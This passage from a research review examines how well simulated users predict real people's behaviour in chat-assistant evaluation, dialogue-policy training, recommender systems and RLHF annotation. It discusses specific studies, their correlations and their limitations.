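Bernard and Balog also examined whether simulators that behave more like users give better estimates. They compared four simulators on each of five conversational agents, each with its own set of reference users. In six of ten comparisons, Kendall's τ between behavioural similarity and accuracy of the estimated success rate was negative. For one agent, ranking the simulators by how closely their action sequences matched those of real users exactly reversed their ranking by accuracy. The evidence is weak because four simulators can fall into almost any order by chance, and because the study calculated success using a formula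 with hand-set weights instead of users' reports.

### Predicting people's ratings

A larger test of simulators for evaluation used real people's opinions. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine assistants. In 450 of them the worker got help with a maths problem, and in the other 459 the worker wrote a document such as an email or a blog post. Afterwards the worker rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The test of a simulator then had four steps:

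1. GPT-4o plays the user and takes the same problem or document to the same assistant.
2. GPT-4o, now acting as a grader, rates the assistant from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers average the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of nine assistants and three difficulty levels (or three types of document).
4. They calculate Spearman's correlation between the simulated and the human averages.

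When the simulator knew only the user's task and background, and reasoned before each message, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also had a profile of the user. For tutoring, the most useful profile described how the student interacted, such as the length of their messages and how often they asked for clarification. For documents, the simulator did best with a full profile, which added the user's preferences and writing habits.

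These results are some of the best support for the use-based view. A tutoring profile that covered only writing style, such as grammar and spelling, gave a correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings, hardly better than no profile. Adding a limit on message length produced the simulated students that a language-model judge found hardest to tell from real ones. The judge's accuracy was about 5 points from chance, compared with 14.5 points for the interaction profile. Yet the correlation with people's ratings was still only 0.63, so the simulator became more lifelike without becoming more useful for evaluation.

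The gains from profiles are probably overstated, because GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation the simulator had to reproduce. The tutoring profiles cover how confident the student sounded and whether they expressed frustration, and a student with a bad tutor is likely to sound lost and annoyed. A profile may therefore carry information about how well the assistant did, which would raise the correlation without making the simulator better at testing new assistants. Dou and colleagues then compared 18 assistants, many of them new, using the same set of profiles for all of them. The figures of 0.77 and 0.70 don't directly measure how accurate the simulator is in that kind of comparison.

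The 27 groups also mix differences between assistants with differences between problems or documents. For the nine assistants alone, the correlation in tutoring was 0.97 without a profile, and the interaction profile lowered it to 0.88. A developer who only wanted to rank tutors would have gained nothing from the profiles. For conversations about documents, the full profile raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.37, which is still poor. But people gave seven of the nine writing assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was hardly any ranking for a simulator to reproduce. Pearson's correlation was 0.93, mainly because two assistants were clearly worse than the rest and the simulator also rated them lower. For the finished documents, the full profile raised Spearman's correlation over the nine assistants from 0.57 to 0.90.

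Some of the remaining error comes from the grader. When GPT-4o graded the real tutoring conversations, its ratings correlated at 0.83 with people's, so replacing the real students with the best simulated ones lowered the correlation by only about 0.06. For documents, the drop was larger, from 0.89 to 0.70. At the level of single conversations, the correlation never reached 0.4 with any profile, but people aren't consistent there either. When two workers used the same assistant for the same document topic, they gave different ratings 78.5% of the time.

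Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, ran new studies with people to test their simulator. They studied AI interviewers, which question people for market research, polling and social science. They tried each of five interviewers on three topics (weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and generative AI at work), with 30 people in each of the 15 studies, 450 in all. The same interviewers then questioned simulated participants. Each had a short persona, six traits such as verbosity and willingness to disclose, and 200 invented memories. For every question, a program retrieved the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a language model used them to write an answer.

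The researchers compared the 15 human averages with the 15 simulated ones on 12 measures, and Pearson's correlation averaged 0.86. It was at least 0.74 on ten of the measures, including how much relevant material the interviewer drew out and how well it adapted its questions. It was lower for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67), both of which the simulated studies also underestimated.

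Real participants rated their own comfort in a survey, while a language model inferred the simulated participants' comfort from the transcripts. Simulated participants said outright when they didn't want to discuss something, and the interviewer moved on. Real participants often didn't say they were uncomfortable, so the interviewer kept probing, and they complained in the survey afterwards.

Some of the high correlations may be easy to get. For example, the number of leading questions probably depends mostly on the interviewer, so even a crude simulated interviewee might reproduce it. Consistent with this, simulated participants running on a small model with 4 billion parameters still reached an average correlation of 0.83. The researchers also set the simulated participants' traits to match what the real participants in these studies reported about themselves, which they describe as their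 only adjustment after finishing the design. A developer predicting the result of a new study wouldn't have those reports.

### Systems that work with only one simulator

When a simulator is used for training, the corresponding test is to train a system with it and see how well that system does with people. Researchers have long known that a good result with the simulator is weak evidence of a good result with people. Kreyssig and colleagues studied dialogue policies, the part of a system that decides what to do next, such as asking for a price range or suggesting a restaurant. They trained policies against two simulators. One followed hand-written rules, and the other was a neural network trained on 1,609 recorded conversations about restaurants. A policy earned 20 points for a successful conversation and lost one point per turn.

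Policies trained with the rule-based simulator succeeded in 99.5% of conversations with it but in only 45.5% with the neural simulator. Policies trained with the neural simulator succeeded in 96.6% of conversations with it and 94.0% with the rule-based one. These policies still showed signs of overfitting. Their success rate with the rule-based simulator was 97.3% after 1,000 training conversations, then fell with further training on the neural simulator.

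Kreyssig and colleagues then had crowdworkers test two policies of each kind, with 250 conversations per policy. The policies trained on the rule-based simulator succeeded in 88.5% and 90.0% of conversations, and those trained on the neural simulator in 91.8% and 93.4%. The test on the other simulator had therefore ranked the two kinds correctly but greatly exaggerated a difference of a few points. This may be partly because the crowdworkers' tasks were all achievable, unlike some of the simulated ones.

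*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) extended this kind of cross-test to six simulators for restaurant search. Three chose their next move using hand-written rules, and three used a model trained on human conversations. To word their messages, some filled in templates, some retrieved real users' sentences and some generated new ones. Shi and colleagues trained one system against each simulator, then tested each system with all six simulators. Volunteers read and rated the simulators' conversations, and 100 crowdworkers tried each system and reported whether it had solved their problem, with half a point for a partial solution.

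| Simulator used in training | Readers' rating of the simulator | System's success with that simulator | Average success with all six | Problems solved for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 3.74 | 90.0% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 3.36 | 95.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 4.01 | 93.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Rules, templates | 4.50 | 97.5% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
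| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 99.0% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, generated sentences | 2.64 | 77.0% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

The system trained with the simulator that readers liked best was the second worst, although it had the highest success rate with its own simulator. Spearman's correlation between people's results and the average over all six simulators, calculated from the table, is 0.83. It is −0.09 both for readers' ratings and for success with the system's own simulator. Six systems are too few for precise figures, but a developer who relied on either of the last two measures would have chosen badly. *GenTUS* (2022), which presents a natural-language simulator, likewise tests each system on simulators it wasn't trained with.

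Unlike Kreyssig and colleagues' results, Shi and colleagues' don't favour simulators that learn from human data. Shi and colleagues counted dialogue acts and found that the learned simulators seldom asked whether there was anything else, so the systems trained on them got little practice with a question that real users do ask. The hand-written rules explicitly included that question. A simulator may imitate the most common conversations well and still leave gaps in what a system learns.

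### An experiment in which only the simulator varies

The most careful test of this kind with language models is by Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed nothing between the copies except the simulated user. All the simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-playing simulators:

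- The plain version had instructions to act as a user with a given goal.
- The second version opened each conversation with a real user's first message and improvised from there.
- The persona version also received a random trait, such as impatience.

The fourth was a trained simulator, which had learned from users' messages in WildChat.

In each training conversation, which lasted up to five exchanges, the simulator pursued a goal taken from a real chat. Two language models, given the goal, then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant until its score stopped improving.

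Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The assistant trained against the plain role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so its training brought no detectable benefit. The assistant trained against the trained simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the assistant trained against the role-playing simulator, and both intervals lie entirely above 50%.

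Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. Each assistant writes the next reply, and language models check it against a list of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training the assistant against the three role-playing simulators, in the order listed above, raised this to 53.6%, 56.6% and 57.7%, so more realistic role-play helped. Training it against the trained simulator raised the figure further, to 61.5%.

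The researchers explain the gap by distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. Each user message determines the situation the assistant faces next. Role-playing simulators tend to send more orderly, predictable messages than people do, so the assistant practises on only a narrow set of conversations. Small errors can also build up, because a poor reply leads to an unfamiliar message, which leads to a worse reply.

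A test by Suh and colleagues supports this. When they paired two of the assistants with the trained simulator, the one trained with role-play (the version with real opening messages) fell further behind the other with each turn. When a role-playing simulator acted as the user, the gap between them stayed about the same.

A more capable model didn't make a better role-playing simulator. When Suh and colleagues ran the persona version on newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of WildBench's requirements, which wasn't a significant improvement on the earlier 57.7%. Size did help trained simulators. Those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters led to scores of 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, although only the step to the largest was significant. The researchers suggest that a stronger model role-plays more fluently without becoming more like a person,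 whereas a larger model that learns from human messages predicts them better. Their explanation for role-playing simulators fits the τ-bench comparison, in which better models weren't reliably better simulators.

The experiment supports both the view that a simulator should behave like a person and the view that it should be judged by its use, since the more lifelike simulators trained better assistants. But the researchers ranked the simulators by testing the assistants they trained, and a similarity score couldn't have measured how much the extra realism improved the assistants.

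The evidence has some gaps. Only the plain role-playing simulator was tested with people, so the persona version might have done better than 50.6%. The participants did only writing tasks, chosen partly to avoid collecting personal information. On WildBench, the two assistants differed most on open-ended work of this kind and did not differ significantly on maths or coding, so a shop whose assistant mostly looks up orders might gain less. WildBench and the trained simulator both draw on WildChat, though on different conversations.

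### Other simulators in place of people

Suh and colleagues propose cross-simulator testing as a cheaper substitute for studies with people. They paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained on, including a second trained simulator, which learned from later WildChat conversations with other assistants. The table gives the language-model judges' average scores, from 0 to 100. Scores are comparable only within a row, because assistants tend to score higher with some simulators than with others.

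| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants look equally good when judged only by the plain role-playing simulator. The other simulators rank the assistant trained with the trained simulator first, as people did. A developer could run this test overnight and pay only for the computing time.

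However, the test exaggerated the gains. When tested with either trained simulator, the assistant that had practiced against plain role-play appeared to improve by 12 points, while people saw no improvement. This is probably because the scores come from the same judges that rewarded the assistants in training. If an assistant has only learned to produce what those judges score highly, changing the simulator can't reveal it. On WildBench, where Suh and colleagues used different judges, the same assistant beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons, which is much closer to the human result.

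The cross-tests by Kreyssig, Shi and Suh and their colleagues all identified the best system but overstated some of the differences between systems. They seem good enough for choosing between simulators but not for estimating how much people will like the result. The results also depend on which simulators are used for testing. Three of the six used by Shi and colleagues shared the same kind of rules, which raised the average scores of the systems trained on those rules. People happened to prefer two of those systems as well, but six equally unrealistic simulators could just as easily have all given the wrong system the highest score.

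### Cost and explanation

Suh and colleagues concede that their measure takes a lot of resources. Each simulator requires training a separate assistant, then running a user study or at least a benchmark built from real tasks. That is too much to repeat for every small change to a simulator's instructions.

A developer can spread the cost of checking a simulator against people over many simulated conversations. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on human conversations, after which each simulated tutoring session cost 9 cents instead of $5.33. This saves money only if the check's results also hold for assistants that weren't part of it. For simulators meant for evaluation, Sun and colleagues use a cheaper check, one of the automated kind that Balog and Zhai list. They weaken a system, for example by hiding earlier turns of the conversation from it, and see whether the simulator ranks the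 versions as people would. AlpacaFarm's developers paid for human feedback once, to confirm that simulated annotators ranked training methods in nearly the same order as people did.

A second complaint is that a bad result doesn't show what to repair. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, write that agreement on rankings gives limited information about why a simulator succeeds or fails. They therefore also measure fidelity, both across the population of users and in individual conversations. None of the six simulators they compared was best on every measure.

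Researchers can explain the results of use-based tests by changing one feature of a simulator at a time. Dou and colleagues did this and found that interaction style affected their tutoring results and spelling hardly affected them. Shi and colleagues examined behaviour after the human tests and found the missing question by counting dialogue acts. In both cases the researchers already had results from people to explain. A developer with a new simulator and no such results has to start by comparing behaviour, without knowing which differences will matter.

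## Recommender systems: predicting choices and live experiments

An online shop can record every item it recommends and what each customer does next. Recommender researchers can therefore start with large logs of choices that people made for their own reasons, while researchers who simulate chat users often have to recruit people for each comparison. MovieLens-1M, a public dataset, holds about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. Large platforms also keep the results of past A/B tests, which show how real customers reacted when the recommendations changed.

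Simulated users are becoming more common in this field. Among the papers on agent-based recommenders reviewed in *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), the share about simulated users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025. The survey lists calibrating these simulators as an unresolved problem.

### What the logs leave out

A log covers only the items that the old recommender displayed. Suppose the shop's page has always shown running shoes to customers under 30 and never walking boots. The log then contains no clicks on boots by these customers, but they might have bought some if they had seen them. A simulator trained on the log will probably predict no clicks on boots either, and a test on another part of the same log will count that as correct.

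Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to reactions that the old system rarely gave people a chance to have:

V = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × pᵢ(new) / pᵢ(old)

Here V is the estimated click rate of the new recommender, and rᵢ is 1 if the customer clicked on the i-th displayed item and 0 otherwise. The two p's are the chances that the new and the old recommender would display that item to that customer. If the old recommender showed boots to 10% of young customers and the new one would show them to 50%, each recorded reaction to boots from a young customer counts five times. The method can't evaluate items that the old recommender never displayed, and it is unreliable for those it rarely displayed, because the result then depends on a few clicks.

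*Simulations in Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini, 2021), based on experience at the travel site Booking.com, reports that estimates from logs have reasonable statistical power only when the new recommender is similar to the old one, and that simulators built by replaying logs have the same bias.

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, tested how well scores on logged data predict results with users who react to what they see. They ran eleven recommenders in six simulated worlds, using formulas to generate the users' behavior. In one, users grew fonder of topics they saw often but got bored when one came up too many times in a row. Recommenders with better scores on the log generally earned better ratings afterwards, though past a certain point a higher score brought little improvement. The researchers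 drew the initial data at random to keep an earlier recommender's choices from influencing it, so the result applies to cleaner logs than a shop would have.

### Three simulators and their scores

Researchers at Woven by Toyota, a technology company, have built three simulators and put them through most of the checks in use. In Bougie and Watanabe's *SimUSER* (2025), each simulated user has a persona inferred from one real person's history. A language model proposes five personas, then plays each one and rates some items that the person chose and some that other people chose. The program keeps the persona with the highest score:

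s = Σ (ratings of the person's own items) − Σ (ratings of other people's items)

Language models tend to like whatever they see, so the instructions also say how picky the person is, judging by their average rating.

In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on real sessions. The model first learns to predict which page follows each action. Then, for each step of a real session, it proposes three actions the person didn't take, gets the result of each, and writes an explanation of why the person's own choice was better. The model is then trained on these explanations and the real choices. A variant, AlignUSER+, adds SimUSER's memory of the user's tastes and a final check on each action.

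*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes ContextSim, which gives each simulated user a daily schedule with places, goals and a budget. The same person might look for travel accessories before a trip and for furniture after moving house.

| Check | SimUSER | AlignUSER+ | ContextSim | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a person's own films from others | 79.1% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 50% by guessing |
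| Error in predicted film ratings, in stars | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 1.21 for a traditional method |
| Exact next action while shopping | 24.2% | 52.9% | 35.4% | 21.5% for a prompted GPT-4.1 |
| Human-likeness of film sessions, from 1 to 5 | 4.41 | 4.58 | 4.60 | No score for real people |

### Predicting a single choice

For the film test, each of 1,000 simulated users looked at 20 films and tried to identify the 10 that their human counterpart had rated. This check is easy to run and uses real behaviour, but people don't necessarily dislike the films they haven't rated. If the simulator picks a film that the person would have loved but never came across, that choice counts as a mistake. Bougie and Watanabe therefore also tested SimUSER on a dataset of items that people had seen and ignored. Its choices matched real preferences about 5% less often on these harder items.

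The large improvement in rating error over matrix factorisation, the traditional method, is weak evidence of accuracy. Matrix factorisation predicts ratings from patterns shared by many users, and here it did worse than always guessing the average rating in MovieLens-1M, which gives an error of about 1.12 stars. Krauth and colleagues point to earlier work showing that badly tuned baselines have given recommender research a false sense of progress.

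The simulators may also benefit from what language models already know about films. Errors rose for every method when the researchers used only films whose genre the model got wrong. A shop's new products would be similarly unfamiliar to the model. In conversational recommendation, some simulators have scored well because the answer had leaked into the test.

Predicting the next action is harder. The data come from OPeRA, a collection of real online shopping sessions, and a prediction counts as correct only if it names the right button or product, or the exact text the shopper typed. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was right 21.5% of the time when prompted to play the shopper. AlignUSER+ was right 52.9% of the time, and AlignUSER, which lacks the extra memory, was right 51.5% of the time. AlignUSER's accuracy fell to 37.3% when the researchers left out the comparison with actions not taken,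 so that step accounts for much of the gain.

It is hard to say whether 53% is good, because nobody measured how often the same shoppers would repeat their own clicks if they redid the session. Each prediction also starts from the real shopper's actions up to that point, whereas in a simulation the program has to continue from its own earlier choices. One wrong click may take it to pages the shopper never saw.

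### Matching overall behaviour

Real shoppers in the OPeRA data visited an average of 5.3 pages per session. The simulators AlignUSER+ and SimUSER averaged 5.1 and 4.6, and a program that acted at random averaged 2.4. AlignUSER+'s purchase rate differed from the real rate by 2.1 percentage points, and SimUSER's differed by 9.9.

ContextSim also imitates when people use a recommender. On the researchers' measure of activity in MovieLens by time of day, real users scored 0.35 in the evening and 0.11 in the morning, and ContextSim scored 0.37 and 0.16. SimUSER, which has no daily schedule, scored 0.25 at all times of day. A shop that wants to test lunchtime recommendations would need a simulator that reproduces these daily patterns.

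However, these figures describe behaviour under one recommender. A simulator that always visits five pages would nearly match the real average in OPeRA but would predict no difference between any two recommenders.

### Asking a language model how human a session looks

GPT-4o produced the human-likeness scores by reading the record of each simulated session and rating it from 1 (most like an AI) to 5 (most like a human). This is probably the weakest of the checks, because the researchers don't report GPT-4o's scores for real sessions, so the simulators' scores can't be compared with real people's. In the ContextSim study, five people also compared 200 pairs of sessions from different methods and ranked the methods in broadly the same order as GPT-4o. This agreement supports the order of the simulators but doesn't show that any of them passes for human.

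A language model can also miss obvious differences. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) asked a Gemini model to tell real conversations about buying clothes from simulated ones. It was right 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing. After training on labelled examples, the same model was right 99% of the time. Even a simple classifier using only single words and pairs of words reached 92%. GPT-4o read records of clicks and ratings rather than conversations, but nobody has shown that it would do better.

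### Replaying past A/B tests

A past A/B test avoids the main weakness of logs, because real customers saw the new recommendations. The Woven by Toyota researchers have results from 55 such tests on a food recommendation platform. Each test covered thousands of sessions, and the outcome was the average number of pages that users visited. For ContextSim, the replay worked as follows:

1. The researchers create one simulated user for each real user in the test, using only information from before the test began.
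2. The simulated users try each of the recommendation strategies that the test compared.
3. The researchers record how many pages the simulated users visit.
4. They calculate Spearman's correlation between the simulated and the real outcomes across the 55 tests.

SimUSER had a higher correlation than two older simulators, and AlignUSER+ had a higher one than SimUSER. ContextSim also beat SimUSER, but its study didn't include AlignUSER. The three papers show the correlations only in charts, and their text gives just the ranking and the significance of the differences (p < 0.05). A significant difference doesn't show that a simulator is good enough to rely on. The correlations are also quite uncertain with 55 tests. A correlation of 0.6, for example, would have a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.75.

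A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the simulator picks the right winner in each test. Suppose each of the 55 tests compared two strategies, and the researchers ranked all 110 by pages visited. Users might visit three pages in one test and six in another because the tests involved different people or seasons. If each test's two strategies were next to each other in the ranking, and the simulator's only error was to swap them in every test, each strategy would be one place off. Spearman's ρ would be 1 − (6 × 110) / (110 × (110² − 1)), or more than 0.999. The papers don't explain how they combined strategies from different tests, and they don't report how often the simulators picked the winner, which is the figure a shop choosing between two recommenders would need most.

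The number of pages visited is also ambiguous, because people may look at more pages when they enjoy the recommendations or when they can't find anything they want. Testing a simulator on sales or returned orders might give a different result. The data are private, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis. All three studies also appear to use the same 55 tests, and a group that keeps improving its simulators against one set of tests may end up fitting them to those tests in particular.

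### Predicting before the result is known

Recording a prediction before a live test starts would be a stronger check. The ContextSim study comes close. The researchers used the simulator to rank possible settings for the platform's recommender, deployed the top-ranked settings and measured how real users responded. They compared these settings with the existing ones, those that scored best on logged data and those that SimUSER preferred.

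| How the researchers chose the settings | Share of items viewed | Items liked | Last page visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing settings | 52.1% | 5.44 | 3.21 |
| Best score on logged data | 53.5% | 5.52 | 3.26 |
| SimUSER | 56.1% | 5.80 | 3.87 |
| ContextSim | 58.9% | 6.12 | 4.15 |

This is some of the best evidence for simulated users in recommendation, because the settings chosen with simulators worked better than those chosen from logged data. But the paper doesn't say how many users were involved, whether the platform assigned them at random or how uncertain the figures are. The first three rows are identical to those in the SimUSER paper from a year earlier, so the platform may have tried ContextSim's settings at a different time from the others, and changes in the season or the menu could explain some of the improvement. The paper also doesn't report how large an improvement the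 simulators predicted, so the comparison can't show whether the predictions were accurate.

### A recommender that is bad on purpose

Most companies have no archive of A/B tests to replay. Meshi and colleagues designed a check that needs only two recommenders, one good and one deliberately bad. They call it counterfactual validation because the simulator must predict how users would react to a system unlike the one it learned from.

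The researchers paid 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes by chatting with a recommender, and collected 4,146 conversations. About a fifth of the tasks used a bad recommender, without the participants knowing. It misread keywords, brought up irrelevant trivia and searched the catalogue using only part of the information about each item. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn. Average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good recommender and 0.23 with the bad one, and frustration was 0.06 and 0.16 respectively. People also accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from the bad one, although this difference was not statistically significant.

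Meshi and colleagues then compared three simulators built on Gemini models. One had only written instructions, which included permission to leave if annoyed. Another also saw three similar real conversations before each message. The third was a model trained on the real conversations. The test itself had three steps:

1. The researchers give the simulator only conversations with the good recommender to learn from.
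2. The simulator talks to the bad recommender, which it has never encountered.
3. The researchers compare the change in its behaviour with the change in people's behaviour.

The researchers measured conversation length, message length, and how often users asked for clarification or accepted a recommendation. They used a language model to judge satisfaction, frustration and confusion. When switched from the good recommender to the bad one, the two simulators that used real conversations showed more frustration, asked more questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. The simulator given only instructions largely failed to adapt. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a Google Research article on *ConvApparel*, describe it as staying unnaturally polite and patient. The simulator given examples also adapted when switched from the bad recommender to the good one. The researchers didn't test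 the trained simulator in this direction because they had too few conversations with the bad recommender.

A simulator has to change its behaviour to pass this test, so the one that always visits five pages would fail. The test resembles Huang's test of whether simulated users push back at the right moments, but uses whole conversations. Even the best simulators differed significantly from people on most measured behaviours, while separate groups of people were statistically indistinguishable from each other. The trained judge that was right 99% of the time also identified nearly all of these simulators' conversations as simulated.

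The language model's judgements of frustration correlated only weakly with what participants said they had felt (τ = 0.17), and so did human readers' judgements (0.12). The model's judgements correlated much more strongly with the readers' (0.49). The simulators therefore reproduced the frustration that an outsider would notice in a conversation, which may not be what makes a customer stop using the shop.

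The bad recommender was also much worse than anything a shop would consider launching. A simulator that reacts to irrelevant details may not respond differently to two decent recommenders. The participants knew that they were using an experimental prototype and weren't spending their own money, so real customers might lose patience sooner. Meshi and Goldman say it is still an open question how realistic a simulator must be to train a good recommender.

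### Screening without an accurate copy

Bernardi and colleagues argue that companies can reasonably give up some realism for a simpler simulation of their customers, provided that live experiments remain part of the process. Their reasons are that companies can run only a few live experiments at once but many simulations in parallel, and that developers can simulate things they don't control in real life, such as a change in customers' tastes. They argue from practice and give no data on how well this works.

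A simulator can help choose which settings to test live even if it often misses the best one. Suppose a shop has 40 possible settings for its recommender and can test four of them live. If it picks four at random, it has a 10% chance of including the best one. A simulator whose top four include the best setting half the time raises that chance to 50%. Simulation is also cheap, with 1,000 ContextSim interactions costing roughly $13 to $16 in computing time.

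For this to work, the simulator must make similar errors for all the candidates. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three language models play film viewers and try five recommenders, from random suggestions to neural networks. Viewers played by GPT-4o mini clicked on 9% of the random suggestions and those played by Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked on 29%, so at least one figure must be far from the real rate. But the order of the five recommenders by click rate was the same with all three models, so a shop could have used any of the models to discard the weakest recommenders.

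That order is less certain among the best candidates. The study is presented as simulated A/B testing, but its "real-world" results are scores on held-out logs, and which of the top two recommenders is better depends on which of two scores is used. The simulator also can't reliably detect differences smaller than its own error.

Screening can also reject good new ideas. A simulator that learned from the old page may reject the recommender that shows boots to young customers, and the shop would never find out whether that was a mistake, because rejected candidates don't get a live test. The shop could also test one or two rejected candidates, chosen at random, to check whether the simulator was right about them.

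Bernardi and colleagues point out that many simulation platforms require developers to rewrite their recommender. The shop would then be screening a slightly different program from the one its customers will use, so the researchers recommend using the same code in the simulation and in the live shop.

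## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: agreeing with annotators

Developers of chat assistants have no log of purchases to learn from, so in RLHF they pay annotators to choose the better of two answers to the same request. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant until it writes answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant on the comparisons directly (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026).

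Most reward models rest on a simple assumption about how scores turn into choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose the shop's assistant writes two replies to a complaint about a late parcel, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. The reward model therefore predicts that annotators will choose the first reply 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the recorded choices.

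Simulated people can act as labellers, making the comparisons used to train the assistant, and as judges, comparing the finished assistant's answers with another system's. If one simulator does both jobs, the developers may never notice its errors, because the judge has the same preferences as the labeller.

### Scripted teachers

The first simulated annotators in this field were short scripts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games, using comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Each task had a built-in score that the researchers hid from the learning system but showed to the script, which always preferred the clip that had earned more. For comparison, other copies of the system learned from the judgments of contractors, who were given a one- or two-sentence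 description of the task.

The researchers compared the trained systems' scores rather than the individual choices, so this was an early test of downstream validity. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. In most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of scripted ones, or slightly worse. One four-legged robot learned better from people, because the researchers had told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the game Q*bert, the system trained by people never got past the first level. The human results come from a single training run per task, so small differences mean little.

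Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, repeated the comparison on nine games and also showed the system how an expert played. People were better teachers than the script only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Some of the problems came from labelling mistakes, but people also judged play by things other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked the character down for dying, which doesn't lower the score. They also preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring, and this trapped the system in repetitive, unproductive behaviour. A scripted teacher can't reveal such problems, because its judgements are based on exactly what the researchers measure.

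In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave scripted teachers human-like flaws, one at a time. One teacher chose partly at random, especially when two clips had similar scores. Another reversed 10% of its answers, and others variously gave more weight to the end of a clip, called close cases a tie, or skipped pairs in which both clips were poor. The two learning algorithms tested often did badly with teachers that gave wrong answers. But Lee and colleagues didn't compare any of these teachers with people, and they acknowledge that a single flaw may not match real behaviour.

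All of these teachers also add up the score over a clip and, errors aside, prefer the clip with the higher total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests that people don't choose that way. A teacher could therefore make mistakes as often as people do and still be wrong about what people like.

### A reward model in place of people

Written answers have no built-in score for a script to read. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people. They wanted to measure over-optimisation, the point in training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. They therefore let a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, play the human:

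1. The gold model picks the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these choices.
3. The researchers optimise an assistant's answers for a smaller model's score.
4. The gold model scores the results, in place of human judges.

One way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the assistant writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The gold score then followed

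R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the assistant's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two). The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With larger reward models β was smaller, so the decline came later. For reinforcement learning, the term βd becomes β log d. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then checked that it held up to 60,000.

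No people labelled or judged anything in these experiments, and Gao and colleagues list validating the synthetic setting as future work. One of their concerns is that the small reward models may resemble the gold model and share its mistakes. Optimising for those mistakes would then raise both scores, and over-optimisation would look milder than it would if people judged the outputs. Unlike human annotators, the gold model is also perfectly consistent.

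Later researchers have used similar substitutes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of real quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats Gao and colleagues' experiment as its closest empirical predecessor. *AlpacaFarm* found the same rise and fall when people did both the labelling and the judging, which supports the general pattern.

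### Running the whole process twice

AlpacaFarm was the fullest validation of simulated annotators in its time. Its developers wanted researchers to be able to choose between training methods without paying for human labels each time. They built 13 simulated annotators from different OpenAI models and prompts. When these produce training data, a program also reverses 25% of the answers to imitate people's inconsistency. A thousand comparisons cost $6, against $300 for crowdworkers. The validation went as follows:

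1. The developers trained LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example answers. Every method started from this assistant.
2. Simulated annotators and crowdworkers separately compared pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions.
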